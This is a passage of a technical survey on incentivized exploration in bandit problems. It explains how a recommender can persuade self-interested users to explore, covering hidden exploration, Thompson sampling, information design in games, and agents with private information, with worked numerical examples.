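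The agents' incentives do not depend on which algorithm the principal has plugged in. The proof assumes the worst, namely that the algorithm asks for an arm every time that arm looks bad. If L is large enough to cover that case, it is large enough for any algorithm. The requirement is that every arm must have some chance ρ of looking better than all the others by some margin τ, once the principal has enough data on the arms that seemed better at first. It is then sufficient that

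L ≥ 2 + (E[highest mean] − lowest prior mean)/(τρ).

The loss in performance is also easy to bound. In every phase, the L − 1 exploiting agents do at least as well on average as the one who follows the algorithm. The regret of a phase is therefore at most L times the regret of one step of the algorithm. Writing R(n) for the algorithm's Bayesian regret over n rounds and c for the length of the collecting stage, the converted version has regret of at most

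L · R(t/L) + c · E[highest mean − lowest mean]

after t rounds. If R(n) grows as √n, the first term grows as √(L·t). With L = 100 and a million agents, the algorithm gets 10,000 steps, with a regret of about 100, and the bound for the whole population is about 10,000 plus the cost of the collecting stage. Without the constraint it would have been about 1,000.

This modular design lets the principal pursue goals that agents don't share. Mansour and colleagues give the example of a planner who wants to identify the worst options so that legislators can ban them. No agent wants to study bad options in detail, but the conversion would get one agent per phase to do so.

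The principal must know the prior exactly to use the conversion, since it has to compute expected rewards from the prior. The same paper gives a second algorithm that needs only the order of the arms by prior mean, the lowest prior mean to within a factor of two, and an upper bound on one threshold that the prior determines. This algorithm compares the arms by their average rewards in the data and drops an arm once it is clearly behind. Its regret is about √T plus a constant, whatever the true means are, whereas the conversion's bound is an average over the prior. Agents can hold different priors, as long as each prior fits the facts the algorithm uses.

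### Thompson sampling

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* shows that Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm from 1933, can satisfy the constraint without conversion. The algorithm draws a possible value for each arm's mean from current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore recommends each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is the best one, given the data.

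Agents will not generally follow Thompson sampling's recommendations at the start. In Kremer and colleagues' example, if arm 1 gave a reward of r, Thompson sampling would recommend arm 2 to agent 2 with probability (5 − r)/10, the chance that arm 2 is better. Averaged over r, an agent who is told "arm 2" expects arm 1 to be worth 1 and arm 2 to be worth 0, so the agent refuses. The problem disappears once each arm has been tried, because rewards are fixed and the principal then knows which arm is better and recommends it.

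With noisy rewards the principal needs more than one visit. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, for independent arms, Thompson sampling is BIC once the principal has

N = C · ln(1/δ)/ε²

outcomes of each arm, where C is an absolute constant. Here ε is the smallest value, over all pairs of arms, of E[(μᵢ − μⱼ)⁺], the average amount by which one arm beats another, counting zero when it does not. And δ is the smallest probability that any arm has of being the best.

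A principal who knew the true means would recommend the best arm, and an agent told "arm i" would then gain at least ε on average by choosing it over any given alternative. With N outcomes per arm, the principal's estimates are off by about 1/√N. When that error is well below ε, the agent still gains on average by following the recommendation. The formula includes a logarithm because an arm that is rarely the best is recommended only in unusual circumstances, when the errors may be larger than normal.

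If agents are willing to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations in one round, they remain willing in later rounds. The overall probability that it recommends arm i is the same in every round, because it equals the prior probability that arm i is the best. A good outcome at arm i raises both the arm's expected reward and its probability of being the best, and a bad outcome lowers both. Because the two move together, an agent's expected gain from following a recommendation of arm i never falls, on average, as data accumulate. If all the arms have the same prior mean, this gain starts at zero, so Thompson sampling is BIC from the first round.

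The principal must fix the time of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, agents could infer something from the timing about what the data showed, and might no longer trust a recommendation they would otherwise accept.

The black-box conversion slows learning permanently, so its regret is a multiple of the original algorithm's. With Thompson sampling, the constraint adds regret only while the principal collects the initial outcomes. After that, the algorithm's regret is about √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, the best possible in the worst case.

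### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins call the loss due to the constraint the price of incentivizing exploration. For Thompson sampling, this loss depends mainly on how many agents the principal needs to collect N outcomes of every arm.

In the restaurant example, suppose restaurant 2's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then ε is 1/30, δ is 1/5, and the formula gives about 1,450 times the unspecified constant C. If C were 1, hidden exploration could collect 1,450 reports on restaurant 2 with phases of 50 diners, since by then the principal knows restaurant 1's quality almost exactly. This would take about 74,000 diners.

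The example above assumed three good dinners on record. The next table shows how the phase length grows with the reputation of restaurant 1 when the principal knows its quality exactly.

| Good dinners everyone has heard of | Restaurant 1's prior mean | Shortest phase that hides one exploring diner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 49 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 9,217 |
| 19 | 0.95 | about 20 million |

Each extra good dinner at restaurant 1 makes the phase about twice as long, or longer, because restaurant 2 can look better only if restaurant 1's true quality is below 0.5, which is almost impossible after nineteen good dinners in a row. So a constant that "depends only on the prior" can exceed the number of customers a business will ever have.

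Some of this loss is avoidable. Plain hidden exploration uses only what the principal knows about restaurant 1, but once someone has tried restaurant 2, the principal can use that information too. With three good dinners on record, a principal who knew both restaurants' qualities could explore with one diner in ten instead of one in 49. What the principal learns from exploring therefore allows more exploration, as it did in Kremer and colleagues' thresholds. If a single visit revealed a restaurant's quality, their policy would guarantee a visit to restaurant 2 within about 300 diners, even in the last row of the table.

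Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm that uses this effect with noisy rewards. Suppose the principal has already explored an arm with probability p. If it recommends the arm only when the data favour it strongly enough, it can make those recommendations better than any alternative by some margin λ. Averaged over everything the agent does not know, the gain is proportional to pλ, which is enough to persuade agents to accept another pλ of exploration. So p grows by a factor of 1 + λ in each phase. If p starts at one in a million and λ is 0.1, exploration becomes certain after 145 phases. Repeating the initial one-in-a-million chance in every phase would take about a million phases on average to succeed once.

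They also prove a lower bound on the number of rounds any BIC algorithm needs to try every arm at least once. The number of rounds their own algorithm takes is at most a power of this bound, provided the priors are not too narrow. For two standard families of priors, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of arms but exponentially with the strength of beliefs, measured by how narrow the narrowest prior is.

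The one exception is the common case in which a single well-known arm competes with new ones. The number of agents needed then grows polynomially rather than exponentially as the well-known arm's prior narrows, which the figure of 300 diners suggests. With two well-known arms among three or more, the growth is still exponential.

Thompson sampling needs comparatively few initial outcomes. For K arms whose priors are all fairly wide, the number can grow as slowly as log K. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could buy these outcomes instead of collecting them through persuasion. Each restaurant that wanted a listing could pay an entry fee to subsidize its own first diners, and the fee would barely rise as more restaurants joined. They leave open whether some other algorithm could collect the data with less regret. Their lower bound is on the number of rounds, and a long collecting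 stage need not have high regret if most agents in it are exploiting.

### Linear and structured problems

Many real problems have far too many arms to try each one, but the arms are related. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d numbers, such as a dish's price, spiciness and portion size, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but shared by all arms, so every outcome gives information about every arm. Thompson sampling is a standard method here too, but collecting the initial data could take a number of rounds exponential in d. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) gives an incentive-compatible way to collect the data in a number of rounds polynomial in d when the available arms form a unit ball, meaning all lists of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. A menu with a fixed list of dishes is not a ball, so the result does not cover ordinary catalogues.

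Slivkins points out that the black-box conversion does not scale to problems with exponentially many actions or policies, such as reinforcement learning, where each agent makes a series of linked choices. Max Simchowitz and Slivkins handled that case in 2024 with a different technique.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, has proved more adaptable. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends it to correlated priors, agents with private characteristics and recommendations that carry extra information. A single analysis covers all three and recovers earlier results as special cases. Sellke and Slivkins had listed correlated priors as an open problem because their proof needs independent arms.

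Ramalingam and colleagues avoid the prior-dependent slowdown by assuming that agents are unsure of their place in the queue. The principal can then run an ordinary low-regret algorithm unchanged, without extra regret, but following its advice is only approximately optimal for each agent. Suppose the algorithm's average regret is r, and each agent believes that every arm has at least a probability α of being the best by a margin Δ. When rewards do not change over time and r is small, an agent can expect to gain at most about r/(αΔ) by disobeying, ignoring constant factors. With α and Δ both 0.1 and r equal to 1/√T, where T is the number of agents, this bound is 0.1 for a million agents, as large as the margin itself, and 0.01 for a hundred million. The population must therefore be very large before the bound guarantees that following the advice is close to each agent's best choice.

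## Several agents in the same round

So far, one agent has acted in each round, and the agent's reward has depended only on the chosen arm. When several agents act in the same round, their choices can affect one another's rewards. For example, if a navigation service sends every driver to a quiet road, the road becomes congested. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) extends incentivized exploration to such cases. The principal can still limit itself to recommendations, provided that the agents play the equilibrium it intends.

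### A game in every round

Before round 1, a state θ₀ is drawn from a known prior over finitely many states, and it stays fixed in every round. In each round, n new agents arrive and play the same game once. Agent i's expected reward uᵢ(a; θ₀) depends on the state and on the joint action a, which lists every agent's choice. If the agents are drivers choosing roads, the state might describe how much each road slows down as traffic grows.

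The principal recommends a joint action, but each agent hears only their own part of it. The principal then sees every agent's action and reward. The principal's reward can be any function of the joint action and the state, such as the sum of the agents' rewards or the lowest of them.

In a given round, the principal holds a signal S, made up of the history and its own coin flips, and applies a rule π that turns S into a joint recommendation. The rule is BIC if, for every agent i, every action aᵢ that it might recommend to them and every alternative bᵢ,

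E[uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ(S); θ₀) − uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ(S); θ₀) | πᵢ(S) = aᵢ] ≥ 0,

where π₋ᵢ(S) stands for the recommendations to everyone else. This is the obedience condition of a Bayes correlated equilibrium. A policy for the whole game is BIC if its rule is BIC in every round, assuming that all earlier agents obeyed.

A recommendation now gives an agent information about the other agents as well as about the state. A driver who hears "take the bridge" may infer that the bridge is fast, or that the service has sent few others there. The condition also assumes that everyone else in the round obeys, an assumption that was not needed when agents acted alone.

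### Why the advice must be private and correlated

*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) gives an example with so many users that no single one affects the outcome. Each user can stay off a platform and get 1, or join and get the smaller of 4y and 4 − 4y, where y is the share of users who join. The platform becomes more useful until half the users have joined, then less useful as it gets crowded.

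Without advice, the share of users who join in equilibrium can be zero, a quarter or three quarters. The average payoff is 1 in each case, so a public announcement that steers users to one equilibrium or another cannot raise it. Suppose the platform instead splits its users into two halves and, with equal probability, privately invites one half, the other half or nobody.

- An invited user knows that the other half has no invitation. Half of all users will join, so joining pays 2.
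- An uninvited user thinks it equally likely that nobody has an invitation, in which case joining pays 0, and that the other half has one, in which case joining pays 2. Joining is worth 1 on average, the same as staying out.

Everyone is willing to obey, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If the platform published the invitations, uninvited users would know when the other half was joining and would want to join too. If it invited each half independently with a probability of one third, the average payoff would be only 10/9, because it would sometimes invite both halves, and the crowding would reduce the payoff from joining to zero.

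Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, apply the same idea to traffic. In their model, a planner who knows the state of the roads sends each driver a private message, so that drivers' selfish route choices come closer to the pattern that minimizes congestion.

A principal with other aims can use the same tools against the agents. An agent who acts alone never expects less from a BIC policy than from choosing based on the prior. But Mansour and colleagues point out that in a game, a BIC policy can leave the agents as a group worse off than the worst equilibrium they could have reached without a principal.

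### Reducing messages to joint recommendations

Suppose a messaging policy τ sends each agent a separate message, and the agents respond with an equilibrium ρ. ρ turns each agent's message into an action, possibly at random, that is a best choice if the other agents also follow ρ. As in the single-agent case, the principal can draw the messages privately, use ρ to pick each agent's action, and tell each agent only their own. If the others obey, they behave as they did under τ, so the single-agent averaging argument applies and obeying is a best choice.

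The reduction also needs an assumption about which equilibrium the agents play. A lone agent has only one rational response to each message, but in a game the same messages may support several equilibria, and the principal must know which of these the agents would have played. The principal must also assume that agents who receive recommendations will play the equilibrium in which everyone follows them. Mansour and colleagues make this assumption throughout.

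### Which joint actions a policy can explore

A joint action is explorable in a given state if some BIC policy recommends it in that state with positive probability in some round. Mansour and colleagues illustrate the definition with one agent per round. Arm 1 pays either ½ in every round or 1 in every round, and arm 2 pays either 0 in every round or 1 in every round. The two arms' payoffs are independent, and each arm's two possible values are equally likely. Agents who are indifferent follow the recommendation. They state that arm 2 is explorable only if arm 1 pays ½.

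This is true of agent 2 but not of agent 3, who cannot tell whether agent 2 has already tried arm 2. With probability ¼, agent 2 has tried it and found that its reward is 1 while arm 1's is ½. Recommending arm 2 then gives agent 3 an expected gain of ¼ × ½ = ⅛. The principal can therefore also send agent 3 to arm 2 half the time when arm 1's reward is 1, which lowers agent 3's expected reward by ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Arm 2 is thus explorable in every state. If arm 2's reward were always ½, agents could never gain from it and would take it only when arm 1's reward was also ½, so whether it was explorable would depend on the state.

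Mansour and colleagues' algorithm for finding all the explorable joint actions works in phases. In each phase, the principal uses linear programming to list the joint actions that some BIC rule could recommend, given the data so far. It then mixes those rules into one that recommends every joint action on the list with positive probability. The mixture is BIC because an average of BIC rules is BIC.

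The principal also reserves one randomly chosen round of the phase for each joint action on the list, and adjusts the other rounds so that the recommendation in any single round has exactly the probabilities of the mixture. Agents cannot tell whether their round is reserved, so they obey. The new data may add joint actions to the list for the next phase.

The 2018 version of the paper stops after as many phases as there are joint actions, which is one phase too few in the example with two arms. One phase for each pair of joint action and state is always enough, because every phase before the lists stop growing adds a joint action in at least one state.

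### Regret in a game

After exploring, the principal uses the best BIC rule given everything it knows. Mansour and colleagues measure regret against the highest expected reward that any BIC policy achieves in any single round. The best joint action would be an unfair benchmark, because agents may not obey the recommendations needed to achieve it, even if the principal knows everything. On the platform, having half the users join every time would give an average of 1.5, but no recommendations that users obey can achieve more than 4/3.

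If rewards are fixed, regret stays below a constant however large the number of rounds T, because exploration takes a fixed number of rounds. If rewards are random, regret grows at most in proportion to log T, and it is measured against policies under which following the recommendation is better than any alternative by at least a fixed margin δ.

Regret grows logarithmically because the principal repeats each joint action only until the average rewards identify the state. With finitely many states, rewards that differ between states differ by at least some minimum amount, so the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. About log T repetitions make mistakes negligible over T rounds. The √T limit for ordinary bandits applies when the arms' means can be arbitrarily close. Mansour and colleagues prove that the log T rate is essentially the best possible, even with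 one agent per round and two actions.

### When obedience is not the only equilibrium

There is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the invitations and stays off the platform, because nobody wants to join an empty one. The average payoff then falls back to 1, and the principal gets no data about the platform.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out a small example in which two agents decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2. It returns 9 if the state is good, and a further 3 if the other agent also invests. Not investing pays 0. The two states are equally likely, and the principal knows the state and wants as many investors as possible.

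| Payoff from investing | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, alone | 2 | −7 |
| Agent 1, with agent 2 | 5 | −4 |
| Agent 2, alone | 1 | −8 |
| Agent 2, with agent 1 | 4 | −5 |

If the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium, the best policy always tells agent 1 to invest. It tells agent 2 to invest whenever the state is good, and with probability 4/5 when it is bad. An agent 2 who hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 5/9 and expects a payoff of 5/9 × 4 − 4/9 × 5 = 0 from investing, which is just enough for it to obey. Agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.2. On average, 1.9 agents invest.

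But if each expects the other not to invest, the expected payoff from investing is −2.5 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2, so neither invests. To rule out this outcome, the principal must make one agent willing to invest alone. It can recommend that agent 1 invest whenever the state is good and in just under 2/7 of the cases where it is bad. Agent 2 will expect agent 1 to comply, so the principal can recommend that agent 2 invest whenever the state is good and in just under 17/28 of the bad cases, including all those in which agent 1 invests, and agent 2 will comply too. This guarantees an average of about 1.45 investors, the most that recommendations alone can guarantee.

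Richer messages can guarantee almost 1.5. When the state is bad, the principal announces this slightly more than half the time. In all other cases it wants both agents to invest, and the state is then good with probability about 2/3. At that probability, investing alone is worth −1 to agent 1 and −2 to agent 2, and each gains 3 more if the other also invests. If the principal just said "invest", it would still be an equilibrium for neither agent to invest, so it gives each agent a private number instead.

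1. In a few of the good cases, both agents get the number 1. The principal makes other 1s much rarer still, so an agent with a 1 is almost sure that the state is good and invests whatever the other does.
2. In all other cases the two numbers differ by one, and agent 1 has the lower number two times in three.
3. Suppose everyone with a number below k invests. Agent 1, holding k, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that agent 2 has the lower number, and so expects at least −1 + 3 × ⅓ = 0. Agent 2, holding k, expects at least −2 + 3 × ⅔ = 0.
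4. Because the principal announces slightly more than half of the bad cases, both values are in fact just above zero. An agent with a 2 therefore invests, then an agent with a 3, and so on.

Every number leads to the same action, so the reduction would merge them all into "invest". Both agents investing would still be an equilibrium, but no agent would hold a 1 and be sure to invest, so it would again be an equilibrium for neither to invest.

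Morris and colleagues call the condition behind this construction sequential obedience. The principal must be able to put the agents in a random order such that each strictly prefers to invest when expecting only those earlier in the order to invest. They prove that, in two-action games where investing becomes more attractive as others invest, every outcome the principal can guarantee even in the worst equilibrium meets this condition. The condition is also nearly sufficient when combined with ordinary obedience.

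The condition shows why 1.5 is the limit. Whatever the order, only one of the two agents can count on the extra 3, so when both invest, their payoffs add up to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 in the good state and −7 − 8 + 3 = −12 in the bad state. The total must be positive on average, so the principal can get both to invest in fewer than half of the bad cases. Getting one agent to invest alone in a bad case would lower the total by 7 or 8, compared with 6 per agent for a pair. The principal can get arbitrarily close to 1.5 but cannot reach it, which is typical of such problems according to *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024).

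Mathevet, Perego and Taneva had already computed the best information to give agents in a symmetric version of this example in *On Information Design in Games* (2020), using agents' beliefs about the state and about one another's beliefs.

### How general the problem is

Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that this limit on the reduction is general. Suppose the state is uncertain and the principal judges a policy by some continuous measure of all its equilibrium payoffs. Unless that measure is the payoff of the policy's best equilibrium, there is some game in which the principal does worse by using only obedient recommendations.

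In the simplest version of that game, each of two agents has a target action, and a coin toss makes one of them the leader. The leader wants to hit their own target whatever the other does. The follower wants to hit theirs if the leader hits and miss it if the leader misses. Agents who don't know who leads care, on average, only about matching the other's hit or miss. If the principal recommends the targets and says nothing else, there is an equilibrium in which both agents deliberately miss. If it also tells them who leads, the only equilibrium is for both to hit their targets.

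When there is no uncertainty about the state, even a principal that expects the worst equilibrium loses nothing by using only recommendations. Agents can ignore its messages and play any equilibrium of the original game, so no policy can guarantee the principal more than its payoff in the worst of those equilibria. Recommending that equilibrium guarantees the same payoff.

Multiple equilibria are much less of a problem when crowding makes options less attractive. Koessler and colleagues show that in large populations where each option becomes less attractive as more people choose it, as when each driver picks one of several separate roads, every information policy has only one equilibrium outcome. Agents who receive obedient recommendations therefore produce the intended result. When routes share stretches of road, different equilibria may produce different traffic patterns, but the drivers'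 expected total payoff is the same in all of them.

In one example, firms decide whether to enter a market. The price is 1 minus the share of firms that enter, and the production cost is 0 with probability ¾ and 1 otherwise. If information is public, firms enter until no profit is left. A principal that knows the cost can instead tell a random three quarters of the firms to enter when the cost is low, and a random one quarter when it is high. A firm told to enter expects a profit of 0.2. A firm told to stay out thinks the two costs are equally likely and would expect zero profit from entering. Under this policy, the average profit across all firms is 1/8 in every equilibrium.

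## Agents who know things the principal does not

In the basic model, agents know only the prior, the policy, their place in the queue and the message they receive. Real diners also know their own tastes, talk to friends and read reviews on other sites. The principal can still limit itself to recommending arms if it can see what each agent knows. Otherwise, the same recommendation may suit some agents and not others.

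### When the principal sees what the agent knows

Suppose agent t knows some fact x, such as a friend's choice of restaurant, and the principal knows x too. The principal can work out which arm an agent with this knowledge would choose after each message, and recommend that arm instead. The averaging argument works separately for each possible x, and obedience now requires

E[μᵢ − μⱼ | recₜ = i, x] ≥ 0 for every other arm j.

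This condition is harder to meet because a recommendation that persuades an agent who knows only the prior may not persuade one who also knows x.

*Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies agents in a social network who see which arms their friends chose, but not the rewards. The planner starts from a scheme for agents who see neither choices nor rewards. In the earlier example with uniform rewards, where arm 2 has reward 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, this scheme has three possible explorers after agent 1 takes arm 1.

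| Agent | Hears "arm 2" if arm 1 paid |
|---|---|
| 2 | less than 0.8 |
| 3 | less than 0.4, or between 0.8 and 0.966 |
| 4 | less than 0.4, or more than 0.966 |

An agent who is recommended arm 2 expects at most 0.4 from arm 1 and therefore takes arm 2, assuming that indifferent agents follow recommendations. At least one of the three agents tries arm 2, whatever reward arm 1 gave.

The scheme fails if agent 3 can see agent 2. When agent 2 takes arm 1, agent 3 knows that arm 1 paid at least 0.8 and refuses to explore. Information can also leak through a third person. A bystander who sees agents 2 and 3 both take arm 2 infers that arm 1 paid less than 0.4 and takes arm 2 as well. So a later explorer who sees this bystander take arm 1 can rule out the low rewards that made the recommendation worth following.

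The planner can prevent both leaks by choosing explorers who cannot see one another and have no friend in common, and by recommending arm 1 to everyone else until the exploration is over. Each explorer's friends and friends' friends are then ruled out as explorers. If a million agents have at most 100 friends each, that rules out up to about 10,000 people per explorer. With three explorers, the theorem's bound on the length of the exploration is 40,000 agents, or 4 per cent of the total.

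A few agents may have many more friends than the others, like a critic with thousands of followers. Whenever a critic arrives, the planner switches to a new subset of the rewards below 0.4 for later explorers. An explorer who sees the critic take arm 1 can then rule out only the old subsets. Bahar and colleagues prove that if at most N^β of the N agents have more than N^α friends, and 2α + β < 1, the share of agents who take the worse arm shrinks to zero as N grows.

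If everyone sees everyone, the planner is in the same position as a principal that must speak publicly, and in the uniform example no scheme can guarantee that anyone tries arm 2. This network has 2α + β = 1, so the bound is tight in the sense that one network on the boundary fails. Exploration can still be possible in networks that violate the condition. For example, a million agents in 250 separate groups of 4,000 friends would violate it, but the planner could pick its explorers from different groups.

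### Agents who hear about the last reward

The problem is harder when agents also see other agents' rewards. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) describes an innkeeper whose guests choose between an old restaurant, whose quality everyone knows, and a new one that looks better beforehand but may be worse. Each guest meets the previous guest and learns where they ate and whether they enjoyed it. A guest who hears a bad report about the new restaurant may choose the old one, and later guests then do the same because they infer that the earlier guest had heard bad news.

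The innkeeper cannot avoid this by running an ordinary scheme on every other guest. If guest 3 sees that guest 2 ate at the old restaurant, guest 3 can infer that guest 1 either ate there too or had a bad meal at the new one. The innkeeper instead uses the following plan.

1. The first K guests choose for themselves.
2. If all K went to the new restaurant and their average rating was high, the innkeeper usually sends everyone there from then on. In all other cases, and in a random fraction δ of these good cases, it announces a switching phase.
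3. During this phase, a guest whose predecessor enjoyed the new restaurant also goes there. Every other guest goes to the restaurant that their predecessor did not choose.
4. After K switches in each direction, enough guests have tried the new restaurant for the innkeeper to judge it, and it recommends the better one to everybody else.

The innkeeper picks δ so that a guest who knows only that the switching phase has begun expects the same reward from both restaurants. Being asked to switch gives guests no information about quality, because the phase contains exactly K switches in each direction whether the new restaurant is good or bad, and guests don't know their place in the queue. The tie therefore holds, even though hearing about a bad meal would normally break it.

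The guests may run out before the phase is complete, which slightly upsets the balance, so the innkeeper adds a small payment for each switch. The total budget for these payments can be as small as the innkeeper likes, although a smaller budget requires more guests. Bahar and colleagues prove that, with enough guests, the average reward comes arbitrarily close to the better restaurant's.

### Asking agents for their type

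The planner and the innkeeper know what each agent has seen, but a principal often doesn't know what an agent likes. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) models this by giving each agent a type, such as vegan or meat-lover. An agent's reward depends on the arm, the agent's type and a fixed, unknown state of the world. Suppose some message would lead vegans to restaurant 2 and meat-lovers to restaurant 1. A principal that cannot tell them apart cannot replace that message with the name of one restaurant.

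The principal could first ask for the agent's type, but it would then have to satisfy Myerson's honesty condition as well as obedience. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, analyse a regulator who wants a depositor to keep money in a bank. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, and the regulator knows which. Suppose leaving the money in pays 0.9 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it isn't, withdrawing pays 0, and the depositor has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time.

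| What the regulator knows | Lowest probability of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The depositor has no tip | 5% |
| The depositor has a tip, and the regulator sees it | 21.5% |
| The depositor has a tip, and the regulator can only ask | 30.7% |

If the regulator sees the tip, it always tells a depositor with a good tip to stay, and it tells one with a bad tip to withdraw in 61 per cent of the cases where the bank is insolvent. If the regulator had to ask for the tip instead, this plan would give depositors with good tips a reason to lie. Their expected payoff is 0.33 if they report the good tip, because they are then always told to stay, and 0.51 if they report a bad one, because they are then sometimes warned to withdraw.

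The regulator must therefore change the plan, and it must also ensure that no agent can gain by lying and disobeying together. Bergemann and Morris point out that in this example the regulator gains nothing by asking. Its best plan is to advise everyone as if they had a bad tip.

### Offering a menu

A principal can avoid the honesty condition by sending a menu that names an arm for every type, such as "vegans, restaurant 2; everyone else, restaurant 1". Each agent reads the line for their own type and gains nothing by lying about it, because the menu already shows the recommendations for every other type.

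The averaging argument then applies to each type separately, so the principal can replace any message with the list of arms that the types would choose on hearing it. A menu m is worth following if, for every type θ and every arm a,

E[u(θ, m(θ), ω) − u(θ, a, ω) | menu m] ≥ 0,

where m(θ) is the arm named for type θ, u is the reward, ω is the state, and all earlier agents obeyed.

With ten arms and five types, there are 100,000 possible menus, compared with only ten possible recommendations of a single arm. Agents also learn more from a menu than from the advice for their own type alone, since the advice to other types may reveal what the principal has found out. This can make exploration harder. A principal that knows the agent's type can give only the advice for that type, so it can explore everything it could explore with menus, and in some cases more.

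### Public, reported and private types

Immorlica and colleagues compare three models. In all three, the principal knows how common each agent type is, and the agent's type and the state together determine each arm's reward.

| Model | When the principal learns the type | Message | Guaranteed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public types | Before the recommendation | An arm | (T − C) · OPT_pub |
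| Reported types | After the recommendation | A menu | (T − C) · OPT_pub |
| Private types | Never | A menu | (T − C log T) · OPT_pri |

OPT_pub is the average reward if every agent takes the best arm that some BIC policy could ever get an agent of that type to try. OPT_pri is the corresponding average for the best menu. The constant C depends on the problem but not on the number of agents T.

Private types can prevent all learning. For example, both restaurants in a town might depend on one cook, who seasons either heavily or lightly with equal probability. Half the diners like heavy seasoning and half like light. The payoffs come from an example by Immorlica and colleagues.

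| | Diner's taste matches the cook's | Diner's taste doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Old restaurant | 3 | 2 |
| New restaurant | 4 | 0 |

Before anyone knows the cook's style, a diner expects 2.5 from the old restaurant and 2 from the new one, so everyone goes to the old one. If the principal knows that a diner who likes heavy seasoning got 3 there, it can work out the cook's style. It then sends diners whose taste matches to the new restaurant and the rest to the old one, and the average reward rises to 3. If types are private, the principal sees rewards of 3 and 2 equally often whatever the cook's style, so it learns nothing however many diners arrive, and the average reward stays at 2.5.

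In this example, a survey question after the meal would solve the problem, because diners would then report their types to the principal. They have no reason to lie, since they have already received their recommendation and will not return.

Reported types are in general as good as public ones for exploration. The principal guesses each agent's type at random and offers a menu that lists an arm for each type. For the guessed type, the menu lists the arm that a policy for public types would recommend. For every other type, it lists the arm that looks best to an agent of that type who knows only the prior and the recommendation to the guessed type. Agents therefore learn nothing from the menu beyond that one recommendation. The principal uses the result if the reported type matches the guess and discards the round otherwise. With five types, exploration takes about five times as long.

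With private types, the principal sees only which arm an agent took and the reward, and several types may have taken that arm. It has to offer each menu many times to estimate the mix of results, and its estimate is never exact. The policy is therefore only approximately BIC, meaning that agents might gain by disobeying, but by at most a small amount δ that the principal can choose in advance.

Whether variety among agents helps also depends on whether their types are public or private. With public types, adding a type never reduces what the principal can explore, because the principal can give the new agents whatever looks best for them and run its old policy on the rest. Adding a type can also help a great deal. In the earlier example where restaurant 1's quality is never below 0.6, nobody tries restaurant 2. If a few diners are allergic to everything at restaurant 1, they will eat at restaurant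 2, and the principal can use what they find to advise everyone else. With private types, variety can hurt. In the town with one cook, the first meal would reveal the cook's style if every diner liked heavy seasoning.

### Private news about past outcomes

Agents may also have outside information about the arms. Suppose the principal doesn't know which agents have seen the whole history in the version of the uniform example where each has a 50 per cent chance of seeing it.

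Agent 1 takes arm 1. If it pays more than 0.4, an informed agent will refuse arm 2, which is worth 0.4 on average. A principal that may recommend an arm only when every possible listener would accept it must then recommend arm 1 forever. With probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, arm 1 has paid more than 0.4 and arm 2 would have paid 1. In that case each later agent loses 0.3 on average, so expected regret grows by at least 0.072 per agent.

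Chakarov and colleagues show that the principal can do much better by accepting some refusals. After agent 1, the principal uses the earlier private plan for this example, with a threshold of 0.799 instead of 0.7. It first recommends arm 2 if arm 1 paid less than the threshold, then recommends arm 2 if that arm has paid 1 or is still untried, and finally recommends the better arm to everyone else. If an agent refuses, the principal makes the same recommendation to the next agent, and so on until someone complies.

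They argue that uninformed agents obey because the advice is worth following at each step. This leaves a gap, because a refusal reveals information. The principal repeats the first step for agent 3 only if agent 2 refused, and agent 2 refuses only after seeing that arm 1's reward was above 0.4. Agent 3 would refuse too if it knew that the principal was repeating the step, but an uninformed agent 3 must weigh all the reasons the principal might recommend arm 2. The figures below round 0.799 to 0.8.

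| Why agent 3 hears "arm 2" | Probability | Average advantage of arm 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 has paid 1, and arm 1 paid less than 0.4 | 0.16 | +0.8 | +0.128 |
| Arm 2 has paid 1, and arm 1 paid between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.08 | +0.4 | +0.032 |
| Agent 2 refused arm 2 | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.040 |
| Arm 1 paid more than 0.8, and arm 2 is untried | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.100 |

The products add up to +0.02, so an uninformed agent 3 obeys. The losses halve in each later round and the gains grow, so uninformed agents continue to obey. The margin is small, though. With the earlier threshold of 0.7, the total would be −0.0025 and agent 3 would refuse.

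The first agent to try arm 2 does so in round 2.8 on average, however many agents there are. Once agents have tried both arms, informed agents choose the better one on their own and uninformed agents are told which one it is, so total regret stays below a constant.

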